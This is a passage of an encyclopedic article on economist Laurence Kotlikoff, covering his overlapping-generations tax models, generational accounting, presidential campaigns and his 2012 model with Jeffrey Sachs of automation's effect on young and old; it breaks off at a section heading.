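# Laurence Kotlikoff: his career, his economics of generations and his work on automation

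## Training, university posts and the Auerbach–Kotlikoff model, 1973–1987

Laurence Kotlikoff (born 1951) is an American economist at Boston University who has spent most of his career studying taxes, pensions and public debt, especially how one generation gains at the next one's expense. He entered the debate on artificial intelligence in 2012, when he began applying the same kind of analysis to smart machines. In his models, the old own most of the capital and the young live on wages, so machines that replace workers move income from the young to the old.

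Kotlikoff took a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Pennsylvania in 1973 and a doctorate at Harvard in 1977. His thesis was a set of essays on Social Security (the US public pension) and the nation's stock of capital, bequests, and who bears a tax in the long run, all subjects he kept working on. His earliest published article, also from 1977, was on a different subject, the movement of slaves between regions of the Old South. He wrote it with Sebastián Piñera, later president of Chile.

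Accounts of the next few years differ slightly. Boston University's staff profile, *Laurence Kotlikoff*, lists him on the economics faculties of UCLA and Yale from 1977 through 1983. The more exact *Curriculum Vitae* (Kotlikoff, 2009) lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at UCLA until 1980, an assistant professor at Yale for a year, and then an associate professor there until 1984, when he moved to Boston University as a professor. In 1981–82 he was also a senior economist at President Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. He chaired his department at Boston University from 1986 to 1989 and again from 2001 to 2005. Michael Manove, the department's vice chairman, described him to the university's student newspaper, The Daily Free Press, as an "entrepreneur" and "a true believer in what he does".

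### Saving over a lifetime

Kotlikoff's early work starts from the life-cycle model, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out in 1954. People in this model save while they work to spend in old age, and they care only about their own lifetime consumption. An overlapping-generations model puts such people of different ages in one economy, and each period a new generation enters as the oldest dies.

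Moving money from young people to old people can lower national saving, because the old spend it over fewer years. Suppose the government takes 100 dollars from a 25-year-old with fifty years left to live and gives it to a 70-year-old with five. If each spreads the change evenly over those years, ignoring interest, the young person spends 2 dollars less a year and the old person spends 20 dollars more. National spending rises by 18 dollars this year while output stays the same, so national saving falls by 18 dollars. After five years the old person has spent the whole 100 dollars, the young person has cut spending by only 10, and the country has 90 dollars less capital than it would have had. Taking the money from people not yet born lowers saving even more at first, since they have no spending to cut.

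The loss grows beyond the missing 90 dollars because workers with less capital produce and earn less, and so save less for their own old age. Tracing this requires a general equilibrium model, in which wages, interest rates and prices adjust until all markets clear together. The economy eventually settles into a new steady state, where its main quantities stop changing.

Auerbach and Kotlikoff (1987), in *Dynamic Fiscal Policy*, teach the mechanism with just two generations, workers and pensioners, and periods of about thirty years. Output per worker is K^α, where K is capital per worker and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Wages are the rest, (1 − α)K^α. Workers spend a fraction β of their wages at once and save the remainder. Pensioners consume everything they have and leave nothing behind, so what the workers save is the whole capital stock of the next period:

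K(next period) = (1 − α)(1 − β) × K(this period)^α

Because α is less than 1, capital grows when it is below its steady state and shrinks when it is above.

The authors then add a government that cuts the income tax for one period, borrows the difference and afterwards holds the debt constant. The debt equals about 5 percent of one period's income. Workers and pensioners at the time spend a little more, and the capital stock drops from 0.177 to 0.158 in the model's units. The lower capital stock then reduces wages, saving falls with them, and the government has to raise taxes to pay interest. Capital ends up at 0.097, about 45 percent below its starting level. Income and wages are 17 percent lower for every later generation, and the tax rate is almost double its level before the cut.

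### How the full model works

A model with only two generations is useful for teaching but too coarse for policy, because it cannot show changes within each thirty-year period. Kotlikoff and Alan Auerbach, then at Harvard, built a much larger version. According to EcoMod's *Laurence J. Kotlikoff*, a profile by an economic-modelling organisation, it dates from the late 1970s and was the first large-scale overlapping-generations model. Other economists had already simulated life-cycle saving, but most had compared only the steady states before and after a reform. That comparison can be badly misleading because it leaves out the generations who live through the transition. People in the distant future may be better off under a new tax only because those earlier generations paid for their gains. Merton Miller and Charles Upton, and later Lawrence Summers, did trace the path between steady states,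 but they assumed that people expect current conditions to last forever. Auerbach and Kotlikoff instead assumed that households have perfect foresight.

The model has 55 adult age groups, which can be thought of as ages 21 to 75. Each household chooses how much to consume and work in every year of its life, but the present value of its spending cannot exceed the present value of its earnings. Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after allowing for interest. Wages vary with age and peak at around 50, when they are 45 percent higher than the starting wage. Households stop working when they value leisure more than the pay. They do not receive or leave inheritances.

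A single representative firm stands for all production. It hires labour and capital until the last unit of each adds exactly what it costs, which fixes the wage and the interest rate. How far these move depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital, such as machines, can replace labour. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Auerbach and Kotlikoff set it to 1, close to the estimates for US manufacturing, which keeps capital's share of income at a quarter and labour's at three quarters. They also hold technology constant, so the model leaves out the technological change that Kotlikoff later studied in his work on smart machines.

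The government can tax income, wages, capital income or consumption, and it can borrow. But the present value of all its future taxes must equal the present value of all its future spending plus its initial debt. A tax cut today therefore requires a tax increase or spending cut later, and the user of the model has to specify which.

No formula gives the solution, so the computer finds it by repeated guessing:

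1. It starts with a guess at the total capital stock, the total labour supply and the tax rates.
2. From these it works out the wage and the interest rate.
3. It calculates what each age group would then choose to earn, spend and save.
4. It adds up these choices, which gives new totals for capital and labour and a new tax rate that covers the government's spending.
5. If the new figures differ from the guess, it blends the two and goes round again.

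The program usually needs ten to twenty rounds to find a steady state. The path between the old steady state and the new one is harder to compute, because what people do this year depends on wages and taxes decades ahead. The program therefore solves for all 150 years of the transition at once. People alive when the government announces a reform make a new plan at that moment, based on their remaining years and their savings so far. The choice of 150 years is arbitrary. Using 140 or 160 would give the same path, but 30 would be too short for the economy to finish adjusting.

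### Who pays for a consumption tax

One experiment in the book replaces a 15 percent tax on all income overnight with a consumption tax that raises the same revenue each year. Economists had long recommended such a switch because it stops penalising saving. In the simulation, the national saving rate jumps from 3.7 to 9.3 percent in the first year and eventually settles about a fifth above its original level. Generations living in the new steady state are better off by 2.32 percent of their lifetime resources, a measure that includes the value of leisure.

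The old pay for much of this. They paid income tax on their earnings while they were working, and they now pay a second tax when they spend their savings. They cannot avoid it because they have already saved. The consumption tax is a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth, which the old hold. People aged about 33 at the time of the switch break even, while older people lose and younger and future generations gain.

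To separate the two effects, Auerbach and Kotlikoff added a hypothetical agency to the model, the Lump Sum Redistribution Authority. It compensates everyone alive at the switch so that they are neither better nor worse off than before, then divides whatever is left equally among everyone born later. That remainder is 0.29 percent of lifetime resources, which means that seven eighths of the long-run gain was a transfer from the old. The remaining gain shrinks to 0.024 percent if the government announces the reform five years ahead, because people rush to consume before the tax arrives. With twenty years' notice, it becomes a loss of 0.18 percent.

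Auerbach and Kotlikoff (1983), in *National Savings, Economic Welfare, and the Structure of Taxation*, used an earlier version of the model that started from higher taxes, 20 percent on wages and 40 percent on interest, and assumed that people work a fixed amount. People aged about 65 lost the most, roughly 2.5 percent of lifetime resources. The burden was heavier than that figure suggests because they had to absorb all of it in their remaining ten years, when their tax bill was more than twice what it would have been. People born five years after the reform gained 12 percent, and those in the final steady state gained 22 percent. The study also found that a mix of wage tax, consumption tax and borrowing would make every generation better off, but the long-run benefit was only about a third as large.

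The gap between 2.32 and 22 percent is a reason to treat such estimates with caution. The two versions differ in starting taxes, growth rates and how readily people shift consumption from one year to another, and the size of the gain depends on all three. The direction of the effect is more consistent. Across eleven sets of assumptions in the 1987 book, the switch to a consumption tax raised the long-run capital stock by between 19 and 28 percent. Auerbach and Kotlikoff wrote that simulation shows "what can happen, although not necessarily what will happen".

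In their experiments with government borrowing, a twenty-year cut in the income tax from 15 to 10 percent, paid for with debt, eventually halves the capital stock and forces the tax rate up to 30 percent. Yet after the first ten years capital is down by only 1.9 percent. A cut that lasts a single year even raises saving at first, by about a third, because people work more while the tax is low and save some of the extra pay. A politician or an economist watching the first few years of data would see little wrong, or even an improvement. Kotlikoff's later work on generational accounting grew out of this worry that the usual figures don't show what one generation passes to the next.

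### Would families undo the transfer?

All of these results assume that people give their children nothing. Robert Barro had already attacked that premise in 1974, in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* Suppose the 70-year-old in the earlier example is the 25-year-old's father, and he already gives her money because he cares how well she lives. If the government takes 100 dollars from her and gives it to him, he gives it back, because his view of how the family should divide its money has not changed. Neither the family's spending nor national saving changes. The argument extends to people not yet born, since the daughter cares about her own children and they will care about theirs. Economists use the term intergenerational altruism for caring enough about one's descendants to pass gains on to them through gifts and bequests. If it is as strong as Barro supposed, public debt and public pensions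 cannot burden later generations, because families offset the transfers that the Auerbach–Kotlikoff simulations describe.

Kotlikoff first challenged Barro's result on theoretical grounds. In a 1983 note he pointed out that marriage links families. If a father cares about his daughter, she about her husband, and he about his own parents and sisters, the chain soon reaches strangers. Barro's logic implies that a man who gains a dollar at the expense of an in-law's in-law will make sure that person gets it back, which nobody believes. Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell reached the same conclusion independently. In 1990, Kotlikoff, Assaf Razin and Robert Rosenthal showed that Barro's result also fails if relatives can refuse a gift, as they plainly can. On this view, parents may be altruistic towards their children without the consequences Barro drew from that altruism.

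Kotlikoff also tested the argument against data. He and Michael Boskin published a test based on public debt and US saving in 1985, and more direct tests using data on families followed in the 1990s. If parents are altruistic in Barro's sense, a parent who is already giving money to a child should make up, dollar for dollar, any shift of income from the child to the parent. What each of them spends should depend on the family's total resources, not on who earned them. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Kotlikoff tested this with records of individual households in a 1992 paper whose title asks whether the extended family is "altruistically linked". They published two more papers, on risk-sharing between and within families in 1996 and on parents' gifts to their living children in 1997. They found little support for Barro's model. Their findings count against full offsetting, but parents who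 hand back part of a transfer would still soften the effects in the simulations, and a life-cycle model without gifts leaves such parents out.

Kotlikoff himself raised a second challenge to the premise. Kotlikoff and Summers (1981), in *The Role of Intergenerational Transfers in Aggregate Capital Accumulation*, asked whether saving for retirement could account for the wealth that Americans hold. They used historical data on earnings and spending at each age to work out how much wealth households could have built up from their own earnings, and found that it was very little. Spending follows earnings too closely over a lifetime to produce the large savings in middle age that the life-cycle model predicts. The rest of the nation's wealth must have come from gifts and bequests.

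Kotlikoff and Summers had a long dispute with Modigliani over how much of US wealth comes from transfers. According to *Intergenerational Transfers and the Accumulation of Wealth*, Kotlikoff and Summers put the share at 80 percent or more of net worth, while Modigliani, defending the life-cycle theory he had helped to create, put it at less than 20 percent. Modigliani also found an algebraic error in the 1981 paper. In *The Contribution of Intergenerational Transfers to Total Wealth*, Kotlikoff and Summers acknowledged the error but considered it minor. They replied that most of his objections were wrong and ignored their main method, which if anything overstated the contribution of life-cycle saving. The true share is very uncertain, since the two estimates are so far apart even though both use US data. *Intergenerational Transfers and the Accumulation of Wealth* provides some outside support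 for a weaker version of the 1981 finding. It concludes that the life-cycle model cannot explain a significant part of US wealth, even with bequests added, and that gifts between living people also matter.

While Kotlikoff was arguing that most wealth comes from transfers, he was also building a model that left them out. He and Summers had written that models centred on retirement saving "should give way" to ones that explain transfers. He and Auerbach acknowledged the conflict. Their 1983 paper cites both Barro and the 1981 study on its first page as challenges to its assumptions, and defends the model without bequests as a benchmark. In their 1987 book, they called the evidence mixed and the model still the best available for questions of this sort. They also admitted that the simulated economy saves only 3.7 percent of its income, whereas the United States had averaged 7.9 percent since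 1950, and that adding Social Security and children to the model lowers the figure further. They attributed this to the difficulty of explaining American wealth without bequests.

Calling the model a benchmark does little to defend the size of its effects, but Kotlikoff's other work offers a better defence of their direction. People can leave large bequests without being altruists. Someone who does not know when she will die and cannot buy a fair annuity (an income for life) has to hold savings in reserve, and her heirs get what she did not spend. Kotlikoff and Avia Spivak studied this problem in a 1981 paper on the family as a partial substitute for annuities. Such bequests can make up a large share of national wealth and still not rise dollar for dollar when the government moves money from young to old. The simulated effects have the right sign as long as bequests do not rise dollar for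 dollar, and the tests with Altonji and Hayashi support that condition. It does not establish the size of the effects, because part of what the old receive will return to the young as accidental inheritances. Later versions of the model included some of what the first had left out. *The Dynamics of an Aging Population* (1989) adds bequests, technological change and international trade, and applies the model to the ageing populations of four industrial countries.

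## Generational accounting, fiscal books and two presidential bids, 1984–2016

In 1984, while he and Auerbach were still refining their simulations, Kotlikoff published "Deficit Delusion" in The Public Interest, a policy quarterly. He already had one reason to distrust the government's annual deficit, since a debt-financed tax cut could look harmless for ten years. In the article he made the more radical argument that the size of the deficit depends on how the government labels its receipts and payments, and that it can change those labels without changing what anyone pays or receives.

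### A tax or a loan

Suppose a worker gives the government 1,000 dollars this year and will neither pay nor receive anything more as a result. The government can call the money a tax. Or it can call the money a loan, promise to repay it with interest in five years, and announce a tax for that year equal to the repayment. At 5 percent interest, the worker will then receive 1,276 dollars and owe 1,276 dollars. Either way she pays 1,000 dollars now and nothing later, but if the government calls the money a loan, it reports a deficit 1,000 dollars larger this year. Relabeling can raise the reported deficit by any amount. The government could tax her 1,000 dollars, borrow a trillion dollars from her, return the trillion immediately as a benefit, and cancel the repayment in five years with a tax. The reported deficit would be a trillion dollars larger, and she would still have paid a net 1,000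 dollars.

Public pensions are the main real case in which the size of government debt depends on the choice of words. The United States calls workers' Social Security contributions taxes, but it could call them loans and call part of each pension repayment with interest. In a piece for PBS, Kotlikoff pointed out that Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Russia made this switch when they "reformed" their pensions. Workers paid their contributions into pension funds instead of to the state, and the state borrowed the money back to pay current pensioners. Chile had been reporting a surplus, which its navy hoped to spend. Adding unofficial debts to the official one does not help, because, as Kotlikoff argues in *Fiscal Child Abuse*, off-the-books debt is just as ill defined and its size depends on the same choice of words.

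Kotlikoff and the Harvard economist Jerry Green later proved the point in general. In any economic model in which people are rational, meaning that they respond to what they pay and receive and not to what those payments are called, the government can report any path of deficits or surpluses without changing the outcome. The proof holds even with uncertainty, missing markets, taxes that distort behaviour, limits on borrowing and governments that break their promises. But the relabelled payments must match the original ones in every circumstance. If Congress might cut a pension in a crisis but would still honour a bond, the relabelled version needs an extra tax that falls due only in that crisis.

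Green and Kotlikoff established that economic theory gives no reason to prefer one labeling convention to another, so comparing deficits between countries, or before and after a pension reform, can mislead badly. People may well respond to labels, though, and courts certainly do. A deficit measured by the same convention every year can still carry information, because a tax cut with no change in labels raises it.

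### How generational accounts work

Kotlikoff wanted a measure that would stay the same whatever words the government used. The reference entry *Generational Accounting* credits Martin Feldstein with pointing out as early as 1974 that a government can move large sums between generations while balancing its budget. If Congress raises payroll taxes and spends the money on higher pensions, the deficit stays the same, but the old gain and the young and unborn pay. In 1991 Auerbach, Kotlikoff and Jagadeesh Gokhale, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, published the first accounts for the United States that measured such transfers.

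A generational account is the present value of the taxes a person of a given age will still pay, less the transfers that person will receive. The accounts rest on a budget identity, with every term in present value:

net taxes of the living + net taxes of the unborn = government purchases − government net wealth

Purchases are goods and services such as defence, roads and schools. They exclude pensions and welfare payments because the left-hand side already subtracts these from taxes. A government in debt has negative net wealth, so debt adds to the bill.

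To calculate the first term, the three economists took official projections of each tax and transfer and used household surveys to divide the totals by age and sex. They assumed that this pattern would last, so if the average man of 30 now pays three quarters as much income tax as the average man of 40, men of 30 always will. They also assumed that payments per person would grow with productivity after the official projections ended. They then weighted each payment by the chance of living long enough to make it and discounted it to the present. They projected government purchases in a similar way. The remainder was the net taxes of the unborn, which they divided so that every future generation would pay the same share of its lifetime earnings.

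If a government owes 10 and its future purchases are worth 100 today, the living and the unborn must together pay 110. If the living will pay 70 over the rest of their lives, the unborn must pay 40. But if taxing the unborn at the same rates as today's newborns would raise only 16, the government is 24 short. This shortfall is the fiscal gap, the present value of all projected spending, including official debt, minus that of all projected receipts. Relabelling payments cannot change the gap. Calling the worker's 1,000 dollars a loan adds 1,000 dollars to the debt, but it also adds a future tax worth 1,000 dollars today.

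In *Who Pays and When?*, an assessment for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Sturrock (1995) ran Auerbach, Gokhale and Kotlikoff's own program and expressed the results as lifetime net tax rates, or net taxes as a share of lifetime earnings from work. The rate was 24 percent for Americans born in 1900 and 37 percent for those born in 1990, and would be 78 percent for future generations. In *Restoring Generational Balance in U.S. Fiscal Policy*, Auerbach, Gokhale and Kotlikoff (1995) updated the figures to 34 percent for children born in 1993 and 84 percent for those born later. In 1993 dollars, a newborn boy could expect to pay $87,200 in net taxes and a future one $215,500. The amounts for girls were $53,200 and $131,500.

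Kotlikoff kept publishing estimates of the fiscal gap for two decades. In 2015 he told the Senate Budget Committee that it was 210 trillion dollars. Comparing a sum that covers all future years with one year's output is not very informative, and he has also expressed the gap as a share of the present value of all future output. One such estimate was 12 percent, which means that to close the gap, the government would have to immediately and permanently raise taxes or cut spending by 12 percent of GDP. Federal revenue is usually a little over a sixth of GDP, so taxes alone would have to rise by about two thirds.

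### What the critics accepted and what they did not

Few reviewers disputed that US policy favoured living generations over future ones. Haveman (1994), in *Should Generational Accounts Replace Public Budgets and Deficits?*, agreed, but objected that the accounts rest on many debatable judgements and that equally reasonable alternatives would give very different figures.

The results depend most on the discount rate. A tax of 1,000 dollars due in fifty years is worth 54 dollars today at 6 percent and 228 dollars at 3 percent. Auerbach and his colleagues used 6 percent, roughly the average return on shares, while the Social Security actuaries use 3 percent for their own long-run estimate. People don't trade claims to future taxes and benefits in any market, so nobody can observe the right rate. In the main case, Sturrock found a difference of 41 percentage points between the rates for future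 generations and for newborns. Under a reasonable range of assumptions about population, productivity and the discount rate, the difference ranged from 12 to 116 points. Future generations always faced the higher rate, and both sides took that as the main result. Kotlikoff's defenders can add that the fiscal gap as a share of future output varies much less, because a lower discount rate increases the present value of both the gap and the output. But Sturrock's range is too wide to give legislators much help in deciding how much to cut.

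Critics also thought it unrealistic to assume that everyone already alive would escape any tax increase and leave future generations to pay the whole bill. Auerbach and colleagues replied that they had never meant this as a forecast. They then redid the calculation with any change in taxes, transfers or purchases applying to everyone from the day it began, and worked out the change needed to give newborns and future generations the same rate. The required changes were far larger than any Congress was considering in its plan to balance the budget by 2002. The reply succeeds, but it also shows that the 84 percent rate expressed the size of the imbalance rather than a rate anyone would actually pay.

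They had a weaker answer to the complaint that the accounts leave out what public money buys. A child's account includes the taxes she will pay for schools but omits her schooling, while a pensioner's account includes the pension. Willem Buiter raised this objection in *Generational Accounts, Aggregate Savings, and Intergenerational Distribution* (1997). Sturrock noted that the national accounts do not value public services for their users either. Those accounts, however, are not meant to measure how the state treats each generation. In an international volume of 1999, Auerbach, Kotlikoff and Willi Leibfritz met part of the complaint by also calculating accounts that treat education as a transfer to the young, though these still left out defence, roads and clean air.

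Buiter's other objections are awkward for Kotlikoff in particular. The accounts hold wages and interest rates fixed, although the Auerbach–Kotlikoff model was built to show how policy changes them. Sturrock estimated that ignoring these changes could lead the accounts to overstate the cost of deficit reduction to newborns by about 25 percent and understate the gain to distant generations by about 65 percent. The accounts would also exaggerate threefold the sacrifice that today's adults must make to treat future generations equally. They also assume that families do not undo the government's redistribution between generations. Kotlikoff and his co-authors could defend this assumption by citing his tests with Altonji and Hayashi.

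James Galbraith, Randall Wray and Warren Mosler rejected the identity itself in 2009. They argued that a government's receipts never have to match its spending, since public debt can last forever. Sturrock had considered a version of this idea, that a government can roll over its debt indefinitely if the growth rate of output always exceeds the interest rate and the deficit before interest stays within a limit. He judged interest rates in 1995 too high for that and called the policy a gamble. It became less risky in the 2010s, when the US government borrowed for years at rates below the economy's growth rate, but such rates are not guaranteed to last.

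In the mid-1990s the General Accounting Office projected that, without any change in policy, the federal deficit would exceed 20 percent of output in 2025 and the debt would exceed 200 percent. The actual deficit that year was about 6 percent, and the debt held by the public was close to 100 percent. Policy did change, so the outcome does not refute the projection, but this rough comparison shows how far deficits and debt can depart from a projection in thirty years. Generational accounts extend such projections indefinitely.

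The White House included generational accounts in three successive federal budgets and dropped them from the 1996 budget. The CBO praised the method as analysis but advised against including it in its regular budget outlook. Other governments took more interest. Kotlikoff (1997), in *Reply to Diamond's and Cutler's Reviews of Generational Accounting*, counted 19 countries that had accounts finished or in progress, most with help from government ministries.

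### Why Americans saved less

The accounts also let Kotlikoff test whether transfers to the old had lowered saving, as his simulations predicted. In 1996 he, Gokhale and John Sabelhaus published a study in the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity of the fall in the US national saving rate, which since 1980 had averaged less than half its level in the 1950s and 1960s. They estimated each age group's resources and spending over the postwar decades, then separated the possible causes of the fall: changes in the age of the population, government purchases, the share of resources each generation held, and the share of its resources each generation spent.

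They traced the decline to two of these. First, Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid had moved resources from the young and unborn to the old, who spend a larger share of what they have each year. Second, the old had begun to spend a larger share than before. They suspected that the same programmes had caused this second change too, because a public pension lasts for life, so retirees need less in reserve, and medical care paid for by the government cannot be saved. This kind of breakdown shows where spending rose but not why, so the link between public benefits and the higher spending of the old is an inference and the less secure half of the explanation.

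The timing fits, and it also supports Kotlikoff's complaint about the deficit. According to the accounts Sturrock examined, most of the postwar transfer to older generations took place from the 1950s through the 1970s, when deficits were low. Congress was raising payroll taxes to pay for larger benefits, and almost none of the transfer appeared in the budget.

### The books

In *Generational Accounting* (1992), written for general readers, Kotlikoff proposed that governments base their planning on generational accounts instead of the deficit. *The Coming Generational Storm* (2004), written with the financial columnist Scott Burns, warned that the retirement of 77 million baby boomers would leave too few workers to pay for the pensions and medical care that the government had promised, and that each year of delay would shift more of the cost to children. Kotlikoff and Burns wanted to replace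 Social Security with individual accounts invested in a worldwide index fund, and Medicare with private insurance vouchers, which would be larger for people in poor health.

*The Clash of Generations* (2012) describes six decades of US policy as a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation of retirees lives on money taken from the next. The comparison fits the transfer, but a Ponzi scheme must collapse when new investors run out, whereas a government can tax, trim benefits or raise the retirement age, as Congress did in 1983.

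Kotlikoff's *Jimmy Stewart Is Dead* (2010) was about the financial crisis. Stewart played an honest small-town banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, and Kotlikoff argued that depositors can no longer rely on such people. Banks borrow for short periods, lend for long ones and take risks that outsiders cannot see, while the government backs them with guarantees that do not appear in its debt. He proposed "limited purpose banking", under which every financial company with limited liability would become a manager of mutual funds and could not borrow to invest. People would keep money for everyday payments in funds that held only cash, and a single federal agency would check and publish what every other fund owned. Losses would fall on the investors who had chosen the risk, and a run could not bring down the system. The drawback is that money in current accounts would no longer finance loans,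 which might make credit scarcer or more expensive.

### Two campaigns and a bill

Kotlikoff ran for president on these proposals in 2012. He sought the nominations of the Reform Party, which Ross Perot had founded in the 1990s, and Americans Elect, a group that planned to choose a presidential ticket by online vote and place it on the ballot across the country. No candidate attracted the support that Americans Elect required. The group shut down its contest in May, and Kotlikoff ended his campaign.

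The next year he campaigned for the Inform Act, a bill to make federal agencies publish fiscal gap and generational accounts regularly. It did not pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Economist Laurence Kotlikoff defends ‘Inform Act’* linked his work to the investor Peter Peterson, who had used generational accounting to argue for cutting benefits, and objected that most recipients had spent their working lives paying for them. The objection is a fair one against accounts that count only future payments, because they make every pensioner look like a net recipient. Lifetime rates include past taxes and differ much less among the generations then living, at 31 percent for people born in 1930 and 37 percent for those born in 1990. The rate rises sharply only for people not yet born.

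The Washington think tank CEPR was harsher in a 2014 commentary, calling his accounting a way to frighten people with "really big numbers" and cut Social Security and Medicare. It argued that the real problem was the price of American health care, more than twice the average in other rich countries. Health costs do drive much of the projected spending, but in 1995 Auerbach and colleagues had assumed slower growth in health costs and federal purchases and still found a sizable imbalance. Others doubted that benefits Congress can cut at any time should be counted alongside government bonds. Kotlikoff replied in a HuffPost column that in Greece bondholders had fared worse than pensioners.

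He ran for president again in 2016, as an independent, with the UCLA economist Edward Leamer as his running mate. They qualified as write-in candidates in 38 states, where supporters had to write their names on the ballot by hand. Most states count write-in votes only for candidates who have filed papers beforehand, usually with a list of people pledged to serve as their electors. The 38 states had enough electoral votes to make Kotlikoff one of six people who could legally have won the presidency, but he won no electoral votes.

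He had said he wanted to offer a platform based on economics. After the election he published the platform on his website as *You're Hired!*, with a subtitle describing it as a playbook for Donald Trump.

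## The 2012 model of smart machines with Jeffrey Sachs

Before he wrote about machines, Kotlikoff studied foreign competition as another threat to unskilled workers. *Dynamic Globalization and Its Potentially Alarming Prospects for Low-Wage Workers* (Fehr, Jokisch and Kotlikoff, 2008) extended the Auerbach–Kotlikoff model to five regions, including China and India, and to workers with low, middle and high skills. In its simulation, Chinese and Indian workers gradually become as productive as Americans with the same skills. Because a larger share of them are unskilled, the world's supply of unskilled labour grows faster than that of skilled labour. High-skilled workers earn 5.8 times as much as low-skilled workers in 2005 and 10.1 times as much in 2100. The low-skilled wage per unit of effective labour falls by 32 percent, but each generation can supply more units than the last, so actual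 pay need not fall by that much.

Ending trade with China and India would keep the low-skilled wage near its 2005 level, but it would cut long-run output in the developed regions by almost a fifth. Better schooling in China and India would work better. Fehr and colleagues found that if new generations of workers there become more skilled, the low-skilled wage ends the century 5 percent higher than it began.

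Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, had also studied trade and inequality, with Howard Shatz in 1996. He and Kotlikoff had written together in 1997, calling for private accounts to replace Social Security. In December 2012, a few months after Kotlikoff's first presidential campaign, they published a short paper, *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012). They asked whether the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, might now be right about unskilled labour. Economists had long dismissed the Luddites because average wages had risen along with productivity. Sachs and Kotlikoff replied that earlier machines still needed unskilled people to run them. For example, a taxi needs a driver, as a horse-drawn coach did, but a self-driving car does not.

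Sachs and Kotlikoff argued that machines that replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive also shift income from the young to the old. Older people have more skills and savings because both take time to build up. They cited Census figures showing that the median income of men aged 45 to 54 exceeded that of men aged 25 to 34 by 4 percent in 1950, 11 percent in 1970 and 41 percent in 2011. The figures for women fit less well, since the older group's lead was 15 percent in 1970 and only 11 percent in 2011, although computers had spread through offices in between. Sachs and Kotlikoff suggested that men had lost more manufacturing jobs to machines, which is plausible, but they also accepted that foreign competition had hurt the same workers.

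### When better machines lower wages

Like the small model that Auerbach and Kotlikoff had used for teaching, this one has two generations, young and old, and no bequests. The young all do unskilled work. They invest their savings in machines and in their own training, and in old age they live on the income from both. Machines and unskilled workers make an intermediate product, which skilled workers turn into final output. In a warehouse, for example, robots and packers move the goods while engineers and managers run the operation.

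Better robots have two effects on the packers. They make the whole warehouse more productive, which tends to raise the packers' pay, but they also do more of the packing, which tends to lower it. The wage falls if

ε_ML > ε_SN / θ

where ε_ML is the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labour, ε_SN is the elasticity between skilled labour and the intermediate product, and θ is the share of output that goes to skilled labour. If ε_SN is 1 and skilled workers receive 40 percent of output, better machines cut the unskilled wage whenever ε_ML is above 2.5. Skilled workers gain in every case.

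All these elasticities are equal in the standard production function, which Auerbach and Kotlikoff had used. Since θ is less than 1, the condition then fails and better machines always raise wages. Economists who relied on that function had therefore assumed from the start that the Luddites' fear was wrong.

The young save a fixed share of their pay, so when their wages fall they buy fewer machines and less training. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less of both, which can push its wages down further. Sachs and Kotlikoff use the term "immiserizing productivity" for a technical improvement that leaves people worse off.

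### Machines ten times as productive

Sachs and Kotlikoff illustrated this with a numerical example:

Q = 10 × N^a × S^(1 − a), with N = L + uM

Q is output, N the intermediate product, S skills, L unskilled labour (fixed at 1) and M machines. Machine productivity is u, meaning that each machine can do the work of u unskilled workers. The young spend half their wages. In period 3, u rises from 1 to 10 without warning and stays there.

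| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime utility of those who are young | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

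The winners are the people who were young in period 2. By period 3 they own all the machines and skills, and their income in old age is about 49 instead of 13. The young of period 3 earn half the old wage but get a much higher return on their savings, so they lose only slightly. Every later generation loses a fifth of its lifetime utility. If savers see the improvement coming, they buy more machines and less training one period earlier, and the wage drops to 2.03 at once.

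The wage first falls to 2.53 because the existing machines do ten times as much work. It then falls to 2.03 because the young put a larger share of their savings into machines rather than skills. After that it stays the same, even though the stocks of machines and skills shrink again between periods 4 and 5. The example therefore does not include the downward spiral that Sachs and Kotlikoff describe in words. When machines replace workers perfectly, the long-run wage depends only on technology, not on saving. The spiral requires machines that are good but imperfect substitutes, because unskilled workers then earn less when the economy has less capital and skill overall.

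### Higher output and lower welfare

Output in the new steady state is a quarter higher than before the improvement, but people are worse off because too little of their consumption comes in youth. They consume about 1.0 instead of 2.55 when young, and about 20.6 instead of 13.0 when old. Lifetime utility in the table is the geometric mean of the two, so consumption in old age would have to rise by 150 percent to make up for the 60 percent fall in youth, but it rises by only 59 percent. "Misery" is still a strong word for this outcome, since people consume more in old age than their grandparents did.

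Whether they lose at all depends on the exponent a. Savers invest in machines and skills until both give the same return, which requires N/S = au/(1 − a). The long-run wage W and return R are then

W = 10a × [au/(1 − a)]^(a − 1) and R = uW

A tenfold rise in u therefore multiplies the wage by 10^(a − 1) and the return by 10^a. If β is the weight that people give to consumption in youth, lifetime utility is proportional to W × R^(1 − β), and so to

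u^[a(2 − β) − 1]

Better machines reduce long-run utility only if this power is negative, which requires a to be less than 1/(2 − β), or two thirds when β is 0.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff give a as 0.5, but the figures above follow from 0.6. The error does not help their case, since 0.5 would produce a loss of 44 percent instead of 21. But the result would reverse if a were only slightly higher than 0.6, or if a stayed at 0.6 and people gave consumption in youth a weight of less than a third.

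Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024) later replicated the model in *Automation and Welfare*, an IMF working paper, setting a to 0.74 and raising machine productivity by 35 percent. The unskilled wage fell from 2.82 to 2.61, but every generation from the fourth onwards was better off than before. The paper nonetheless repeats the general claim that automation lowers the welfare of all later generations. Both values of a are assumed, not estimated, so neither example can show which outcome is more likely.

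### A levy on the old

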